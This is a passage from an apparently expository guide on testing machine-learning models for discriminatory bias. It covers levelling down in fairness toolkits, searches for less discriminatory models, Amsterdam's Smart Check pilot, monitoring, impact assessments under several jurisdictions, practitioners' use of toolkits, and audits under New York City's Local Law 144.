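Toolkits usually narrow a gap both by raising the worse-off group's rate and by lowering the better-off group's. They try to equalize the rates while losing as little accuracy as possible, and changing the predictions the model was least sure about reduces accuracy least, whichever group they belong to. The software therefore selects some women the model had narrowly rejected and rejects some men it had narrowly selected. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran a reweighing example from AI Fairness 360 and the example from Fairlearn's quick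 start guide, the latter with a slightly more complex model and three different constraints. Each time, the gap shrank partly because the better-off group did worse.

Mittelstadt and colleagues' main example is a model for predicting lung cancer that misses more cases among Black patients than among White patients. Developers can find more of the Black patients' cancers by accepting more false alarms. If they then make the model miss more cancers in White patients to equalise the detection rates, nobody benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum detection rate for every group, such as finding at least 80% of cancers, which they call "levelling up".

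This argument is persuasive for cancer, but less so when places are limited. Our employer's model originally selected 428 people. If the employer can't interview more than that, women can gain interviews only if men lose them. In either case, a report on a correction should give each group's rates before and after, because the gap alone doesn't show whether the correction raised one group's rate or lowered the other's.

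### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The employer may be able to reduce the disparity with little or no loss of accuracy. Two models can each be right about 80% of applicants but wrong about different people, so one may select many more women than the other. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) defines a less discriminatory alternative as a model that serves the firm's goals equally well with less disparate impact. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and Kim (2024) argue that firms should have to search for such models, because one "almost always exists".

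The simplest search is to retrain the model many times with different random settings and keep the least discriminatory version that is accurate enough. Because this could go on forever, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule. The developer first decides how much money narrowing the gap is worth. If each percentage point is worth €10,000 and training another model costs €100, the search should stop once the next model is likely to narrow the gap by less than 0.01 percentage points on average. The method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on that improvement, which the developer can show to a court. On public credit and housing data, each new model after about the sixtieth narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent.

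A developer who stops at that point knows only that more retraining of the same kind is not worthwhile. Other inputs or another type of model might still do better. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) suggests searching across model types as well as within one, and demonstrates this with mortgage lending.

American lenders have done such searches for years. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people in and around the industry, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Most described removing one input at a time and retraining. A few described building thousands of models and choosing the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance.

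The decision about how much performance to give up was nearly always ad hoc and often bitterly contested. According to one interviewee, some modellers would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a performance measure because the original scored 0.50. The interviewee also asked why a lender that lets a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it won't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Lenders that refuse seem to have no good answer. The employer can avoid this argument by writing the acceptable loss into its bias profile before it starts searching for alternatives.

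Lenders also worried that using data on race to correct a model would itself be disparate treatment. Many kept this data, and even the test results, from the people who built the models. One engineer said builders would be told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another firm gave its builders an automatic bias estimator but limited how many times they could run it, to keep them from working out the demographic data from the results.

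*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that loans to Black borrowers and to men were less profitable than loans to others, which suggests that the lender's model favoured both groups. Adding race and gender to the model would correct its risk estimates but violate fair lending law.

The pressure to search may be weakening. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination. Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently found the underlying statute still prohibits it. But their interviewees said they worked mainly to satisfy the regulator's examiners and worried less about lawsuits.

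### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a model, corrected it and tested it again, but the correction failed in live use. The main accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which analyses the model, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article.

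Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

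The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

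In autumn 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. Its criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. But the council opposed the project itself, and wrote in March 2022 that it "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The council considered it disproportionate to run everyone through an algorithm when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the project.

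It decided to equalise the share of each group that the model flagged wrongly, because needless investigations do harm. The original model did badly on this measure, but not on every measure:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
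| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city also ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators recheck the people it flagged, with no consequences for those applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man. The city also tested its caseworkers, which is rare, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

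The team then reweighted the training data by nationality, giving more weight to Western applicants with real problems and non-Western applicants without them, and less to the others. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared on the city's measure. But Lighthouse Reports found that the two groups now differed more in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. A gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not looked for, had also grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might still discriminate against combined groups, such as women with a migration background.

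The live pilot ran in 2023, from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on the model, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

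Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, given how many of the training records were investigation-worthy. The threshold could easily have been raised. The reversal is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the z-score for the difference would be about 1.4, below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, it would be 2.1, above that cutoff.

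Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about one more year to refine the model but acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

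Stopping was reasonable, since the model had failed at its main task even apart from the bias. But the city returned to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to them was also a decision. By the time of the 2025 article, Amsterdam had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. The council's objection would apply even to a model with equal error rates, because the city would still have put every applicant through an algorithm to find a small number of frauds.

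The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still contains the pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups "more equally" on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Monitoring a model in use

An organisation that corrects a model has to keep checking it, because the people it scores may change. Suppose a model flags 60% of the cases that deserve investigation and 30% of those that don't. If half of all cases deserve investigation, two-thirds of the flags are correct. If only a tenth do, fewer than a fifth are correct, although the model hasn't changed. Disparities can also shrink, so a test from one year can be a poor guide to another. *Applied and Filtered*, the audit of Barcelona's employment agency, found that the gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

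Monitoring must also cover what people do with the scores. If the employer's model recommends half of each group, and recruiters accept 90% of the recommended applicants from group A and 70% from group B, the final selection rates are 45% and 35%, a ratio of 0.78. The employer can find the source of this gap only if it records both the recommendation and the decision. The Barcelona agency kept no record of why its analysts included or excluded candidates, or of whom the search platform left out.

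Past decisions affect the data for the next model. The employer learns how good applicants are only if it interviews them, so a suitable woman whom the model rejects never appears in the records as a mistake. If the employer retrains the model on those records, the model may repeat the error, and the data will appear to support it more strongly. Interviewing a small random sample of applicants who scored below the threshold would give the employer some evidence about the people the model rejects. The employer also needs to know how the people it hires turn out. The Barcelona agency did not systematically collect the outcomes of its shortlists.

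Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, as they did with the Dutch student grants. They are a poor measure of how common a problem is, since people complain only if they suspect something went wrong. The employer should tell applicants that it uses a model, give them someone to contact, and record which job and which stage each complaint concerns. A few similar complaints are enough to justify running a test.

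Other triggers for retesting are a new model version, a different threshold, a new type of job and a new source of applicants. A low impact ratio should be one too, but small samples cause false alarms. Suppose the model treats two groups equally, selects half of each, and screens 50 applicants from each group every month. Group B's ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance in about one month in eight. If the employer combines six months of data, a ratio that low will occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but a real disparity could go unnoticed for half a year. The employer could instead run a full test whenever the ratio is below 0.8 in two months of the same quarter, which would happen by chance in about one quarter in twenty.

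## Using test results in an impact assessment

The employer now has test results, a record of any correction and a plan for monitoring. Somebody still has to decide whether to use the model, and an impact assessment is the usual place to make that decision and write down the reasons. Most assessments go through roughly the same stages, and test results matter at each of them without settling any:

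| Stage | What test results add | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the model predicts better than recruiters or a simple rule | Whether the employer should screen people this way at all |
| Affected people | How many people from each recorded group the model selects and rejects | People who never applied, and groups with no data |
| Harms | How many people in each group suffer each kind of error | How grave each error is for them |
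| Evidence | Counts, rates, confidence intervals and checks on the labels | Whether the label stands for the right quality |
| Safeguards | Rates before and after a correction; how often recruiters overrule the model | Whether a rejected applicant can realistically contest the decision |
| Decision | Whether the model meets the tolerances in the bias profile | Whether the benefits justify the remaining harm |
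| Review | Whether the rates have changed in use | Whether the purpose still justifies the system |

An impact assessment starts with the purpose of a model because, once a team has spent months getting the model to pass its tests, few people will want to ask whether the employer needed the model. People can easily mistake a good result for evidence that it did, but the result only shows how the model performs at a task somebody had already chosen.

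Test results are also weak evidence about whether people can contest a decision. The employer can count how many appeals succeed, but a suitable applicant whom the model rejected cannot know that the rejection was a mistake. She may never appeal because she assumes that other applicants were better.

### A sample entry

Suppose the employer tests a new version of its model on 2,000 past applications, 1,000 from each of two groups. In group A, 500 applicants are suitable and the model rejects 100 of them. In group B, 200 are suitable and it rejects 40. It also wrongly accepts 50 unsuitable applicants from group A and 80 from group B.

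The counts are the same as in the earlier example of conflicting measures, so the model has equal error rates (it misses 20% of suitable people in each group) but an impact ratio of 0.53. The assessors have to work out what these figures mean for the applicants.

The 140 people the model missed each lose the chance of a job they could do. If the employer expects 6,000 similar applications next year, it will turn away about 420 suitable people, 300 from group A and 120 from group B. A manager who has to approve the model will probably understand this figure better than a miss rate of 20%. How badly a rejection hurts an applicant depends on things the test did not measure. Someone with several other applications under way may hardly notice, while someone in a town with one large employer may have to move. The employer can find out more by talking to past applicants.

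The 130 people it wrongly accepted lose less, perhaps a day and a train fare. But precision is lower in group B, which may lead interviewers to judge suitable candidates from that group more harshly.

The same counts would describe different harms if the model instead chose which welfare claimants to investigate for fraud. The 140 misses would be frauds that nobody investigated, and the 130 wrong acceptances would be innocent people under investigation. The most worrying figure would then be the 80 innocent people investigated in group B, who make up 8% of everyone in that group, compared with 5% in group A.

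The entry should record two uncertainties. With so few suitable people in group B, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in miss rates runs from about −7 to +7 points, so the test has not shown that the model meets the employer's 5-point tolerance. The low impact ratio also raises the question of whether only 20% of group B were really suitable. Recruiters and the model both rejected 720 people from group B. If just 14 of them were suitable, group B's real miss rate would be 54 out of 214, or more than 25%. Rereading all 720 applications at five minutes each would take 60 hours, and rereading the 450 from group A that both rejected, for comparison, would take another 38. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend on answering the question.

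The usual remedy is an appeal, but if a tenth of rejected applicants asked for one, and every review reached the right answer, only about 14 of the 140 would get their interview back. Having recruiters read every application just below the threshold would probably help more of them. The finished entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The model rejects applicants before interview; about 6,000 applications next year |
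| Test | 2,000 past applications, threshold 0.6; the label is a recruiter's past verdict |
| Result | Misses 100 of 500 suitable people in A and 40 of 200 in B; wrongly accepts 50 and 80; impact ratio 0.53 |
| Who is harmed | About 420 suitable people a year lose an interview, 300 from A and 120 from B |
| How badly | Serious for people with few other employers nearby, moderate for others, according to 20 past applicants |
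| Not established | Whether the miss rates differ by less than 5 points; whether the labels for group B are right |
| Before launch | Blind rereading of the 1,170 applications that recruiters and the model both rejected |
| Remedy | Recruiters read all applications just below the threshold; anyone rejected can ask for a review by a recruiter who does not see the score and can grant an interview |
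| Remaining risk accepted by | The director of human resources, with name and date |
| Do not launch, or stop, if | The miss rate exceeds 25% in either group; the gap exceeds 5 points; or reviews overturn more than a fifth of contested rejections |
| Next review | After six months, or before any new version, threshold or type of job |

In the test, 140 of the 1,310 rejected applicants were suitable, or about 11%, so the limit of a fifth is about twice the rate the test predicts. The person who signs off on the risk must be able to stop the system, which rules out the data scientist and the provider. Her signature makes her accountable for the risk, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable to the applicants who bear it.

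### What the main instruments require

Few official instruments demand an entry as specific as this.

| Instrument | Who has to use it | What it requires of bias testing |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | The questionnaire asks whether a documented process for testing the data exists; the directive requires tests for unintended bias before launch |
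| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score credit or assess risk for life and health insurance | A description of the risks to affected groups, using the provider's information; no test by the deployer |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Nobody; it is voluntary guidance | Fairness and discrimination are among the impacts to consider; no measure or tolerance |
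| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI | Testing before deployment and an assessment of data quality and likely impacts; no particular comparison between groups |

Canada's questionnaire gives a system a score that places it in one of four impact levels. Answers about safeguards earn points, and a department that collects at least 80% of these points gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. That reduction would move a system with a risk score of 58% from level III, where a person must make the final decision, to level II, where the system may decide alone. A documented process for testing data earns its points whatever the results. The directive also requires the tests themselves, and departments have to publish the completed assessment, so outsiders can at least see what a department said it would do.

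Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. These include an impact assessment in which an official accepts the remaining risk. Agencies must stop using systems that do not comply, unless they obtain a waiver. The 2024 memorandum it replaced was more specific about bias. It required agencies to check for significant disparities between demographic groups, and to stop using a system if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

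In the EU, the deployer of a high-risk system must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using it. The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. The deployer must then notify the authority that supervises the market. Test results come from the provider, whose instructions must, where appropriate, report how the system performs for particular groups. A deployer that copies those figures into its assessment satisfies the wording of the law, even if its own applicants differ from the people in the provider's test.

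Our employer does not have to do this assessment if it is an ordinary private company, even though the AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk. The employer will normally need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. That assessment also covers risks to people's rights, but the GDPR doesn't specify a bias test for it either.

The high-risk duties, including Article 27, were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union has postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring or credit software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider that starts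 selling a hiring model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid these duties indefinitely.

Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the same reform makes the assessment easier to complete. The EU's AI Office will develop a questionnaire, with an automated tool, and deployers may refer to or copy relevant parts of their data protection assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but if the data protection assessment contained no comparison between groups, the new assessment may not either.

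### Colorado's repeal

Colorado came close to requiring private employers to carry out impact assessments. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required deployers of high-risk systems to assess them every year, including for the risk of algorithmic discrimination, and to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. According to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026), the law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April.

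The AI company xAI sued, claiming that the Colorado AI Act violated free speech and equal protection. The state's attorney general joined xAI in asking the court for a delay (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which dropped the impact assessments, the risk management programmes and the duty of care.

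From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires deployers to tell people that they use automated technology in important decisions such as hiring. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, deployers must explain what role the technology played. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

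Supporters of the repeal mostly cited the law's cost and complexity. Polis had signed the 2024 law with reservations about its "complex compliance regime", and businesses lobbied against it. Even the law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that it was "pretty aggressive", though he said he had never meant to hurt AI (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

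The civil liberties group EPIC objected to the loss of what it called important safety and testing requirements. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) also criticises the new law for exempting many industries and for not letting individuals sue under it. But civil society and business groups were each divided over the bill. At a Senate hearing on 5 May, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability coalition and the Colorado Technology Association supported it, while Consumer Reports and the state's Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists no witness as opposed. Some supporters may have preferred a narrower law to one that a court had blocked.

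The argument about burden is stronger against an annual document about general risks, which can cost a lot and help nobody, than against bias testing. An employer that already has group data and outcomes can compute the rates in an afternoon. The new rights are also a poor substitute for a test. A rejected woman may learn that a model scored her application, but she would not learn from the explanation that the model misses 35% of suitable women and 20% of suitable men. Developers must disclose known limitations and risks, but a developer that never compares groups will not know of any disparity.

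The dispute is now about the detailed rules. In October, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). He also complained that the state had published no estimate of the costs. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

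California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law and may do more to encourage testing. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that businesses there must generally offer people an opt-out or a human appeal. Hiring tools are exempt if they only assess ability to do the job and do so without unlawful discrimination. An employer that wants to rely on this exception will need evidence that its tool meets those conditions. However, the rules apply only to technology that substantially replaces human decisions.

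### How people use toolkits at work

An impact assessment can be no more reliable than the tests it draws on. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) described interviews with 35 practitioners at ten large companies and a survey of 267 others. Later researchers summarised its main finding as a gap between the methods researchers offered and the problems product teams had.

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) gave practitioners records of about 650 Portuguese school students and asked them to build a model to decide who needed tutoring. The practitioners then spent half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one, and tried to use it while thinking aloud. All eleven people who completed the study had encountered fairness problems in their jobs, but none had used a fairness toolkit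 before.

Nine of the eleven participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of these nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features, without considering that other columns might act as proxies. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, but five of them switched to a yes/no prediction when they saw that the toolkits handled those better. This matters for tutoring because a yes/no label treats a student who just fails the same as one who is far behind. Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one thought through what the choice of measure or sensitive feature might imply.

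The time limit may have encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would do the same at work. Deng and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, and between 21 and 56 answered each question. Five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, and 14 of 24 agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution. Twenty-two of 24 said demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test, so asking for specific results in an impact assessment could influence whether they test.

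*Fairness Set and Forgotten*, by Cannavale, Voria and colleagues, examined the code of projects that use fairness toolkits. The search found 1,096 GitHub repositories that seemed to use one, but only 20 remained after filtering out everything except practical machine learning applications. Developers in these projects mainly used a few measures, which they added early and rarely changed. They seldom used methods for reducing bias, and when they did, they added them later and soon removed them. This pattern is consistent with testing once and moving on, but it doesn't prove neglect, since a developer can run the same test every week without editing the code.

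Companies may behave differently from open-source projects, but the available evidence isn't reassuring. de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. The interviewees worked on four projects: sign-language translation, models for the energy industry, language models in education, and facial recognition. Fairness testing was mostly ad hoc. Data scientists and programmers ran it, and the company's professional testers played a small part.

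Some staff checked for bias using accuracy, precision and recall (the true positive rate). These measures reveal a disparity only if someone calculates them for each group. Interviewees also described missing data, a lack of suitable tools and pressure to deliver. One said the pressure "prevented us from investigating bias issues in some situations in depth". The study covered a single company and the interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes, but Deng and colleagues had found similar time pressure.

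### How results get lost

The results of even a careful test may not reach the person who decides. Participants in Deng et al.'s study wanted charts and reports they could show to coworkers outside engineering, and one survey respondent said "overly complicated metrics" were hard to explain to business colleagues.

The employer's directors could approve the original model without learning that it failed both of its tolerances, even if nobody lied. The data scientist might report that the true positive rate is 0.80 for men and 0.65 for women, that the impact ratio is 0.64 with an interval from 0.54 to 0.75, and that the labels are recruiters' verdicts. Her manager might shorten this to "some disparity in recall, under investigation". The project report for the directors has one line for each risk, and the line for this one might be only "bias testing: complete".

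Each summary left out something the directors needed. The first omitted the size of the gap and the doubt about the labels, and the second omitted the result altogether. It helps if the data scientist writes the sentence for the directors herself, using counts of people: "The model rejects 35 of every 100 suitable women and 20 of every 100 suitable men." The assessment form can require this sentence, the tolerance and the words "met" or "not met" on the page that the director signs.

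Test results can arrive too late to influence the purchase. If an employer tests a model after signing a three-year contract, a bad result threatens the budget and the reputation of whoever chose the provider. Testing first, or making the purchase conditional on the result, makes it much easier to reject the model.

The engineers need information too. They need to know which error the employer considers worse, and may not be able to guess. They also need to see the test results, which some American lenders keep from them.

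### Whether assessments become paperwork

Some evidence supports sceptics who say that organisations decide first and fill in the assessment afterwards. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute found little evidence that algorithmic risk assessments change what organisations do, and studies of toolkit use since then suggest that many organisations have no settled process that could lead to such changes. Colorado's assessment duty might have provided a large test of whether assessments change what organisations do, but the state repealed it before any company had to comply.

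Amsterdam's decision to stop its welfare fraud model is some evidence to the contrary. The city ended the project because of measured results, although an earlier objection in principle had not stopped it. But the model had also failed at its main task, so the bias figures alone might not have led the city to end the project.

A measured result is harder to ignore than a general statement. A claim that "the model misses no more than 25% of suitable people in either group" can be proved false, which is hardly possible with "staff will monitor the system for bias." If the model exceeds the limit, the director has to stop it or explain in writing why she changed the limit. But figures can also make a weak assessment look rigorous. The employer in the sample entry could report the equal miss rates, omit the impact ratio and the doubts about the labels, and appear more scientific than an employer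 who reported everything. Preventing this usually requires someone outside the project who can check the assessment against the data.

Organisations could also collect better evidence on whether their assessments change decisions. Before each assessment, the project's owner could write down what she plans to do, and afterwards record what she did. If the plans stay the same through thirty assessments in a row, either the projects were all unusually well designed or the assessments are a formality.

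## Using test results in an audit

The employer's impact assessment relies on the word of people who built, bought or tested the model. An auditor has to tell somebody else, such as a regulator or a rejected applicant, whether the results are true and whether they are good enough. A toolkit report cannot support that judgement alone. It might give an impact ratio of 0.85 but leave out the threshold, the version of the model and the applicants with no group on record. An auditor of the hiring model would need the following:

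| What the auditor needs | For the hiring model | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | True positive rates within 5 points, impact ratio of at least 0.8 | The employer picks a measure on which the model does well |
| Scope | The screening model alone, or everything from the advertisement to the interview | Readers mistake a result for one stage for a verdict on all hiring |
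| System version | The model file and threshold, plus the prompt for a language model | The auditor tests a model that nobody uses |
| Data access | The complete log of applications, from which the auditor draws the sample | The employer hands over a favourable sample |
| Code to rerun the tests | The scripts and library versions | Errors in the arithmetic go unnoticed |
| Independence | No stake in the result | The auditor softens the findings to keep a client |
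| A consequence for failure | The employer withdraws the model or explains publicly why it hasn't | The employer files the report and carries on |

Audits vary widely in how much of this they cover. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls the field "muddled and imprecise".

### Who does the audit

| Type of audit | Usual access | Who chooses the questions | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
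| Internal, by staff outside the development team | Almost everything | Management | Management decides, and outsiders may never hear of it |
| Commissioned from an outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the client and the auditor together | Depends on the contract, or on a law that requires publication |
| Regulatory | Whatever the law or the company allows | The regulator | Recommendations, orders or fines |
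| Uninvited, by journalists, researchers or campaigners | Whatever a user or customer can see | The auditor | Publicity, a complaint or a lawsuit |

Internal auditors have the most access to a system, but they work for the organisation they are examining. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) warns that such audits can give false assurance, which critics call "audit washing". The EU's AI Act nevertheless relies on providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring software, to check their own procedures and documents against the Act and sign a declaration that they comply. No outside body has to examine these systems before they go on sale, though authorities can demand the documents later. Providers of hiring software do not have to carry out these checks until December 2027, because the EU postponed the requirement.

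*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) cites research from other fields in which independent third parties produced better audits than internal teams or contracted assessors. The client influences the questions in a commissioned audit, even if the auditor is an outsider. The 2020 audit of pymetrics, for instance, did not cover the results for individual positions, where later researchers found adverse impact.

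A regulator can ask questions the company would not have chosen. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent, and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. An impact ratio computed from the tools' scores would have missed these filters, because recruiters applied them separately. Other tools guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names instead of asking. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part.

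Uninvited auditors have the least access, but one of them, Global Witness, exposed the gender gap in who saw job advertisements on Facebook. It did not need access to the algorithm or the company's permission, because Facebook gives advertisers statistics about who saw their advertisements. Meta's defence is that its system looks for the people most likely to be interested. That may explain the gap, but it does not help a woman who would have applied for a mechanic's job and never saw the advertisement. Two equality bodies, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's Defender of Rights, found discrimination in 2025, but they cannot force Meta to change the system.

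Outsiders would find it harder to test our employer's model, because the employer doesn't publish totals for men and women. New York City has tried to solve this problem by making employers commission audits and publish the results.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results.

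The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases its decisions 40% on the tool's score, 30% on the CV and 30% on a written test is therefore covered, but one that gives each a third is not, even if it uses the same software. Our employer is covered because a score below 0.6 is enough for a rejection.

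The rule also requires that a computer set at least some of a tool's weights or inputs. Groves and colleagues point out that this excludes a tool whose weights were set by hand, even if someone chose them in order to discriminate. The law also excludes tools that only advertise jobs or search for people who haven't applied, so it would not cover a system like Facebook's.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations. These rows come from an invented example in the rule:

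| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.83 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Native American or Alaska Native women are the only group in the full example with a ratio below 0.8. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. These 17 women make up less than 2% of the data. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that small, but must explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

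For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. This can be misleading because few employers interview half of their applicants. As in the earlier example with bell curves, the same scores can give an acceptable ratio between groups when the cutoff is near the median, and a much lower one when the employer interviews only the top tenth.

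The data may come from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, adds that the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position. Suppose our employer adds its 600 men and 400 women to a pool in which other employers selected 3,000 of 6,000 men and 3,000 of 6,000 women. The pooled selection rates are 50% for men and 49% for women, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.98 even though its own ratio is 0.64.

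If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP sets no standards. The auditor must not infer anyone's sex or race. DCWP does not approve auditors, but they must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

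Employers publish the summary on their own websites, and the city keeps no central register. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and explain how to ask for an alternative. They do not have to offer one, although commentators often call this rule a right to opt out.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 could publish it and comply fully. DCWP states that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The law's supporters expected publicity to be enough, because applicants would avoid employers with bad results and employers would demand fairer tools.

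### Employers that published nothing

This could work only if employers published their audits and applicants could find them. In late 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

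The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They might not have used such a tool, might have decided that theirs was outside the law's scope, or might have sent their notices by email. Because employers make these decisions themselves and need not explain them, outsiders cannot tell whether an employer's silence is lawful. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

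The sample came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell University students, so the rates may differ in other parts of the job market. But selective publication seems likely. Several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule, yet only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

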